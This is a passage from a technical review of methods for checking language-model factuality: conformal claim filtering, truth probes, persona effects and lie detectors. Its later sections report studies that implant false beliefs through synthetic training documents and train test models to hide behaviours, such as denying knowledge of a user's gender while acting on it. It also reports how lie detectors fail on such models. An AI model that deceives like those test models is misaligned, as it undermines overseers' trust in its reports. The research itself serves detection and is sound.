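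*Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) describes an alternative to deletion. The system favors complete answers whose claims have high combined scores, and it calibrates how high that score must be. Its answers were more useful than filtered ones at the same target, especially when the claims depended strongly on each other.

### Separate thresholds for separate groups

An average guarantee, like an average ECE, can hide differences between topics. One threshold for all questions may leave too many errors in answers about law and delete too many true claims about sport. No method can guarantee a given accuracy for every question without further assumptions, so researchers have tried to guarantee it for groups of questions.

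*Conformal Prediction With Conditional Guarantees* (2023) provides a general method that works even when groups overlap. Cherian and colleagues adapted this method to language models in 2024, using a threshold that depends on features of the question and answer. Their system can also relax the target error rate for some answers to keep more claims. In *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses*, Noh, Lee and colleagues (2026) consider relaxing the rate unsuitable for medicine and law, where users may need a fixed rate.

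Noh and colleagues' own system sets a separate threshold for each group, such as each type of medical question. It also compares the threshold with a new quantity, the running product of an answer's claim scores from highest to lowest. For claims scored 0.99, 0.97, 0.90 and 0.60, the products are 0.99, 0.96, 0.86 and 0.52, so a threshold of 0.85 would keep the first three. If the scores were perfect and the errors independent, the product would be the exact probability that all the kept claims are true. The guarantee holds without either condition because the threshold is set using labeled answers. They combine scores from several language models to make the products more accurate, and report that the system meets its targets while keeping substantially more claims than earlier methods.

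However, every group needs its own labeled answers. *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?* (2026), a study of predictions about Alzheimer's disease, gives the minimum as 1/α − 1, rounded up, which is 19 cases for an error rate α of 5%. With fewer cases, the position in step 3 would be beyond the end of the list, and the only safe choice would be to delete everything. Ten subjects would require at least 190 fully labeled answers. Even with 19 answers per subject, each subject's threshold would be the highest of its 19 safe thresholds, so a single false claim with a score of 0.99 would make the filter delete almost everything in that subject.

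## What a probe's score measures

A probe can be well calibrated whether it detects a sign of truth or only something that usually goes along with truth in its data. It could be detecting any of at least five properties, and a claim like "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris" has all of them. The claim is true, a language model relies on it in other tasks, the model gives the same answer every time, the sentence is a likely one, and any labeler would accept it. To tell which property a probe detects, researchers need claims that have some of these properties but not others.

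### Five candidates and how to separate them

| What the score may track | Test | Result if the score tracks it |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | Train the model on documents that present a false claim as fact | The score stays low |
| The model's belief | Do the same, and check that the model now relies on the claim in other tasks | The score rises as the model starts relying on the claim |
| The model's confidence in its own answer | Instruct the model to give a wrong answer, so that it writes one confidently without believing it | The score is high |
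| How plausible or common the sentence is | Compare likely falsehoods with unlikely truths | The falsehoods score higher |
| Agreement with the labeler | Have an expert find claims that the labeler got wrong | The score follows the label, not the fact |

These tests need controls because a higher score could reflect either belief or plausibility. Training a model on documents that present a claim as fact also makes the sentence stating that claim more likely under the model. One possible control is to train another copy of the model on documents that repeat the claim but call it a misconception.

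Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, ran tests close to the first two. They implanted 24 false claims, one at a time, in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. For each claim, they trained the model on 40,000 generated documents, such as news articles and textbooks, written as if the claim were true. One claim was that cakes usually bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. They then checked whether the model used the claim in related tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven.

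The training often worked, and linear probes often scored the implanted claims much like true ones. The exceptions were claims that contradict basic knowledge, such as an inverse cube law of gravity. When the researchers used only a persuasive prompt, the model still applied the false claim in many tasks, but its hidden states remained distinct from those for genuine knowledge. The probes' scores therefore matched what the model had learned in training more closely than they matched either the facts or the model's output. A fact-checking probe will probably score an error as true if the model's training data repeated it often enough.

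Confidence explains some results better than belief does. In the experiment by Yax and colleagues, models were trained to predict their own accuracy. Their predictions began to track how consistent their answers were early in training, and how accurate the answers were only later. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about hallucinations. It separates errors based on a strong learned association with the subject from errors without one. Calling Sydney the capital of Australia is probably an error of the first kind. On errors of that kind, detectors that read a Llama model's internal states had AUROCs of only about 0.48 to 0.69, which suggests that they detect whether the model is recalling something rather than whether it is right.

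A probe's score partly reflects how plausible a sentence is. Servedio and colleagues found that a probe's accuracy fell when the false sentences were as likely as the true ones, but stayed well above chance.

The possibility that a probe's score measures agreement with the labeler is harder to rule out, because most studies train and test on the same kind of labels. Obeso and colleagues had a stronger model relabel some test answers, and their probes' AUROC hardly changed. However, the labeler's errors may be too small a part of such a test to affect the overall result much. A clearer test would measure the probe's scores only on the answers the labeler got wrong.

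### A third answer besides "true" and "false"

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, reject three assumptions that many truth probes share.

One assumption behind a two-way probe is that truth and falsehood are opposite ends of a single scale, so the scores of a claim and its denial must add up to 1. But a model that has learned nothing about a subject may support neither a claim about it nor the claim's denial, and the probe must still place the claim on that scale.

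Another assumption is that labels based on the facts match what the model has learned. "The city of Bissau is in Congo" is false, but a model that never encountered Bissau in training has no grounds for treating the statement as false. A score of 0.5 is ambiguous because either the model or the probe may lack the information.

They also reject the assumption that the signal is always at the last token. "Boston is in the US." becomes true or false at "US", and the model may not carry all of that information forward to the full stop.

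Their own probe, sAwMIL, reads every token. To learn what marks a true statement, it is enough to follow these steps:

1. Train a linear classifier on whole statements, assuming that at least one token in each true statement carries the signal and that no token in the other statements does.
2. Use this classifier to select the highest-scoring tokens, keeping only those in the part that settles the matter, such as "Latvia" in "The city of Riga is in Latvia."
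3. Train a second linear classifier to separate the selected tokens from all the others.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad repeat this for false statements and for statements that are neither true nor false. They then combine the three rescaled scores, z, into probabilities:

p(true) = exp(z_true) / [exp(z_true) + exp(z_false) + exp(z_neither)]

If the scores are 2 for true, 0 for false and 1 for neither, the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.09 and 0.24. A conformal step can then return a set of labels, such as "true or neither", that contains the right label with a chosen probability.

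Researchers tested 16 models with about 3 to 14 billion parameters on statements about the locations of cities, the uses of medicines and the meanings of words. A separate category of statements used names that a program invented to resemble real ones, as in "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate."

The two-way probes, including difference-of-means, often confidently classified these invented statements as true or false. When asked directly, the models tended to overuse one answer. The three-way probe did better on average and transferred better to the other subjects. A simpler three-way classifier that reads only the last token did about as well on familiar subjects, so much of the improvement there probably came from training on examples of the third category, which the two-way probes did not have.

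Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also shifted hidden states along each probe's direction, just before the word that makes the statement true or false. They measured how much more this changed the probability of the correct word than the probability of a random word. On a standardized scale, the effect was 0.439 for sAwMIL's "true" direction and 0.155 for difference-of-means. Bürger and colleagues' classifier reached 0.411 despite transferring poorly, so a direction can influence a model's output without being a reliable detector of truth.

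The directions for "true" and "false" were not exact opposites, which supports the case against a single scale. The evidence on what a model knows is weaker, because the new probe still learns "true" and "false" from factual labels, which may not match the model's knowledge. Its third category also consists of invented names, whereas an extracted claim may concern an obscure detail about a familiar person. A probe could recognize strange names without detecting that the model doesn't know such a detail.

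### Changing the labels

A probe that has found a clear boundary between true and untrue statements should still accept most true statements after researchers relabel the doubtful cases and retrain it. Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Representational Stability of Truth in Large Language Models*, using the same three subjects, 16 models and type of probe. They first trained each probe to separate true statements from everything else. They then relabeled one group of the other statements as true, retrained the probe on the same hidden states, and counted how many verdicts on true test statements changed.

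| Subject | Invented names relabeled | Fictional statements relabeled | Random noise relabeled |
|---|---|---|---|
| City locations | 4.8% | 1.1% | 2.8% |
| Medicines | 12.2% | 1.3% | 4.2% |
| Word definitions | 40.6% | 8.2% | 7.3% |

Fictional statements, such as "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean," had little effect when labeled true, probably because their hidden states are far from those of true statements. Statements with invented names have hidden states much closer to those of true statements, so labeling them true moves the probe's boundary and leaves some real facts on the wrong side. For word definitions, the original probes accepted 6,915 true statements across the 16 models, and the retrained probes rejected 3,233 of them.

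Dies and colleagues attribute the instability mainly to the models' unfamiliarity with the invented names. The size of each group may also matter. The word dataset has 3,500 statements with invented names and 2,469 true ones, so relabeling the former as true more than doubles the "true" class. Group size can't be the whole explanation, because the medical dataset has proportionally fewer invented names than the city dataset but less stable verdicts.

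The same choice arises when a verifier finds no evidence about an extracted claim. Obeso and colleagues count such claims as hallucinations, while another team might leave them out. The experiment suggests that this choice could also change the scores of claims whose truth is not in doubt.

### Playing a scholar of 1500

A model playing a role can assert things it would normally treat as false. In *Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them* (Ghosh, 2026), Qwen, Llama, Gemma and OLMo models played a European scholar living in 1500. In this role, they accepted 41% to 89% of the falsehoods that people believed at the time, compared with 3% to 6% normally. The truth probe's scores for these falsehoods also moved toward "true".

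The persona may change the model's answer by changing its belief. To test this, Ghosh removed the truth direction from the hidden states. Researchers usually do this by subtracting the part of each hidden state that lies along the direction. If the answers depended on that part, most of the persona's effect should have disappeared, but it shrank by only 0% to 13%. Scores from a probe at the position of the generated answer had correlations of 0.82 to 0.94 with the answers, but the probe's direction accounted for only 1% to 18% of the effect. A probe can therefore predict an answer well without reading the information that produces it.

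These results come from a forum post and cover only linear probes. Ghosh is fairly confident about the effect but less certain about the mechanism. A model might also store the same information in several places, in which case removing one direction would leave the other copies intact.

A larger study, *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026), found that role-play has less effect on probes. It used 15 historical personas, including Charles Darwin, and compared falsehoods that each character would have believed with falsehoods on the same topics that the character would have rejected. Darwin, for example, would have accepted "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves." A prompt made a 70-billion-parameter Llama model identify as the character every time but changed its internal representation of truth only slightly.

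On a scale where the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1, training on answers written in character raised the scores of falsehoods the character believed by only 0.05. A more thorough form of character training raised them by 0.12. In a separate test on a model whose training had made it broadly malicious, scores rose by 0.28 for falsehoods that denied historical atrocities or praised those responsible.

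Even under prompting, the probe for all 15 personas gave higher scores to the falsehoods a character would have believed than to the matched ones. So both Ghosh and Sturgeon et al. found that a persona affects a probe's scores, though they used different prompts and measures and disagree about the size of the effect.

Restating each claim in a fresh prompt should avoid most of this problem because it removes the persona from the text, but the problem is harder to avoid when probing the original tokens. Context other than role-play also matters. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) found that surrounding sentences often change probe scores even when they are irrelevant to whether a statement is true.

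### Lies and honest mistakes

A fact-checker should flag both lies and honest mistakes. A lie detector detects only conflicts between a statement and the model's belief, so even a perfect one would miss honest mistakes, which involve no such conflict.

To test a lie detector, researchers need to know what the model believes. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), a study from the UK government's AI Security Institute, points out that a model trained to call the sky green is lying only if it still believes otherwise. It may have come to believe the claim, or learned to repeat it without holding any belief about it. The study reviewed seven families of models that other researchers had trained to deceive and found limited evidence that most of them believed the contrary of what they said.

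They therefore trained 13 new test models with seven kinds of hidden behavior, and kept only responses in which the model's written reasoning showed the relevant belief. For example, one model reasons that the user is female and uses feminine forms when it translates the user's words into French, but denies knowing the user's gender when asked directly. On new tasks of this kind, the gender models acted on the belief 60% of the time in one version of Qwen and 78% in another.

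Cooney and colleagues compared these models with models prompted to lie about quiz questions. They tested detection of the prompted lies in 31 open models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters, and it generally improved as models became more capable. The table shows the results for lies that came from training.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted → trained lies | AUROC, prompted → trained lies |
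|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on facts stated under honest and deceptive prompts | 0.85 → 0.52 | 0.91 → 0.75 |
| Probe on the model's yes-or-no answer to "did you lie?" | 0.81 → 0.65 | 0.87 → 0.75 |
| Classifier using answer probabilities for 50 unrelated questions | 0.85 → 0.50 | 0.93 → 0.62 |

The first probe still ranked lies above honest answers much more often than chance would, so its low accuracy came partly from a threshold that was no longer suitable. A language model that read the test models' reasoning did best, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. However, the researchers had used the same reasoning to verify the beliefs, which gave that language model an advantage.

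This problem is hard to avoid. Proving that a model secretly believes something is itself a form of lie detection, so the researchers can only build test models whose lies at least one known method can detect.

Different kinds of lies can also require different training data. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) found that linear probes transferred well between five basic types of truth and to most earlier tests of honesty, but the probes had an AUROC of only about 0.55 when a model changed its answers to agree with the user. A probe trained on all the types together did well, so the hidden states contained a usable signal.

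Honest mistakes are probably far more common than lies in ordinary answers, so a low factuality score is not evidence of a lie.

### An argument from logic

Jansma (2026), in *Truth is not a direction*, argues that no probe could ever capture truth completely. The argument adapts a theorem by the logician Alfred Tarski, which states that a sufficiently expressive language can't contain a complete definition of truth for its own sentences. English can describe a probe and its output, so Jansma considers this sentence:

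"The truth probe's score for this sentence evaluates to FALSE."

If the probe outputs "false", the sentence is correct, and if it outputs "true", the sentence is incorrect, so the probe is wrong either way. This argument applies to any probe, linear or not.

Intermediate scores solve only part of the problem. If "This sentence is not true" has degree of truth x, then x must equal 1 − x, since the sentence denies its own truth. That gives x = 0.5. But "This sentence has truth score less than 0.5" has no consistent score, because any score below 0.5 makes it true and any other score makes it false.

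Jansma tested a small probe for Qwen3.5-4B on paradoxical sentences. The probe classified 94% of 36 ordinary test sentences correctly, but its scores on the paradoxical ones followed no clear pattern. It classified "This sentence is written in English" correctly, so self-reference alone does not explain the erratic scores.

The argument rules out a probe that is right about every sentence, but it matters little for everyday factual claims. "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw" doesn't mention the probe, and its truth doesn't depend on the probe's output. Tarski's theorem allows a complete definition of truth for a limited set of sentences, as long as the definition is in a richer language. It therefore doesn't prevent a probe from being right about every birthplace or invoice total. An extractor could discard claims about the probe.

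The argument also applies to other ways of checking facts, so it is no reason to prefer them to a probe. A person or a system that searches the web would have the same problem judging "You will mark this sentence false". The errors in actual tests have more ordinary causes, such as facts that the model never learned. Jansma accepts that probes work surprisingly well in simple cases.

### Uses that don't depend on belief

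A checker can be useful even if nobody knows whether it measures belief. Cooney and colleagues describe a weak and a strong hope for lie detectors. The weak hope is that a detector can help as one tool among several, even if it detects something that only accompanies lying. The strong hope is that it can support confident statements about a model's beliefs, such as a 95% probability that the model does not believe it has a certain goal. They consider the weak hope plausible and the strong one far out of reach.

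In fact-checking, the weaker standard is enough for deciding which claims a person should check first, which need a web search, and which form fields can skip review. These uses require only that the scores predict errors on claims similar to those being checked, and a team can test this on a labeled sample. Small models that check larger ones already work on this basis.

Knowing what a probe responds to helps predict which errors it will miss. If it relies on plausibility or on the model's confidence, for example, the labeled sample should include enough slightly wrong dates and common misconceptions to measure the probe's accuracy on each separately.

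Other uses require more evidence. Concluding that a model knew the right date and concealed it requires evidence of what the model believed. Using the score as a training reward requires evidence that the score keeps predicting errors as training changes the model.
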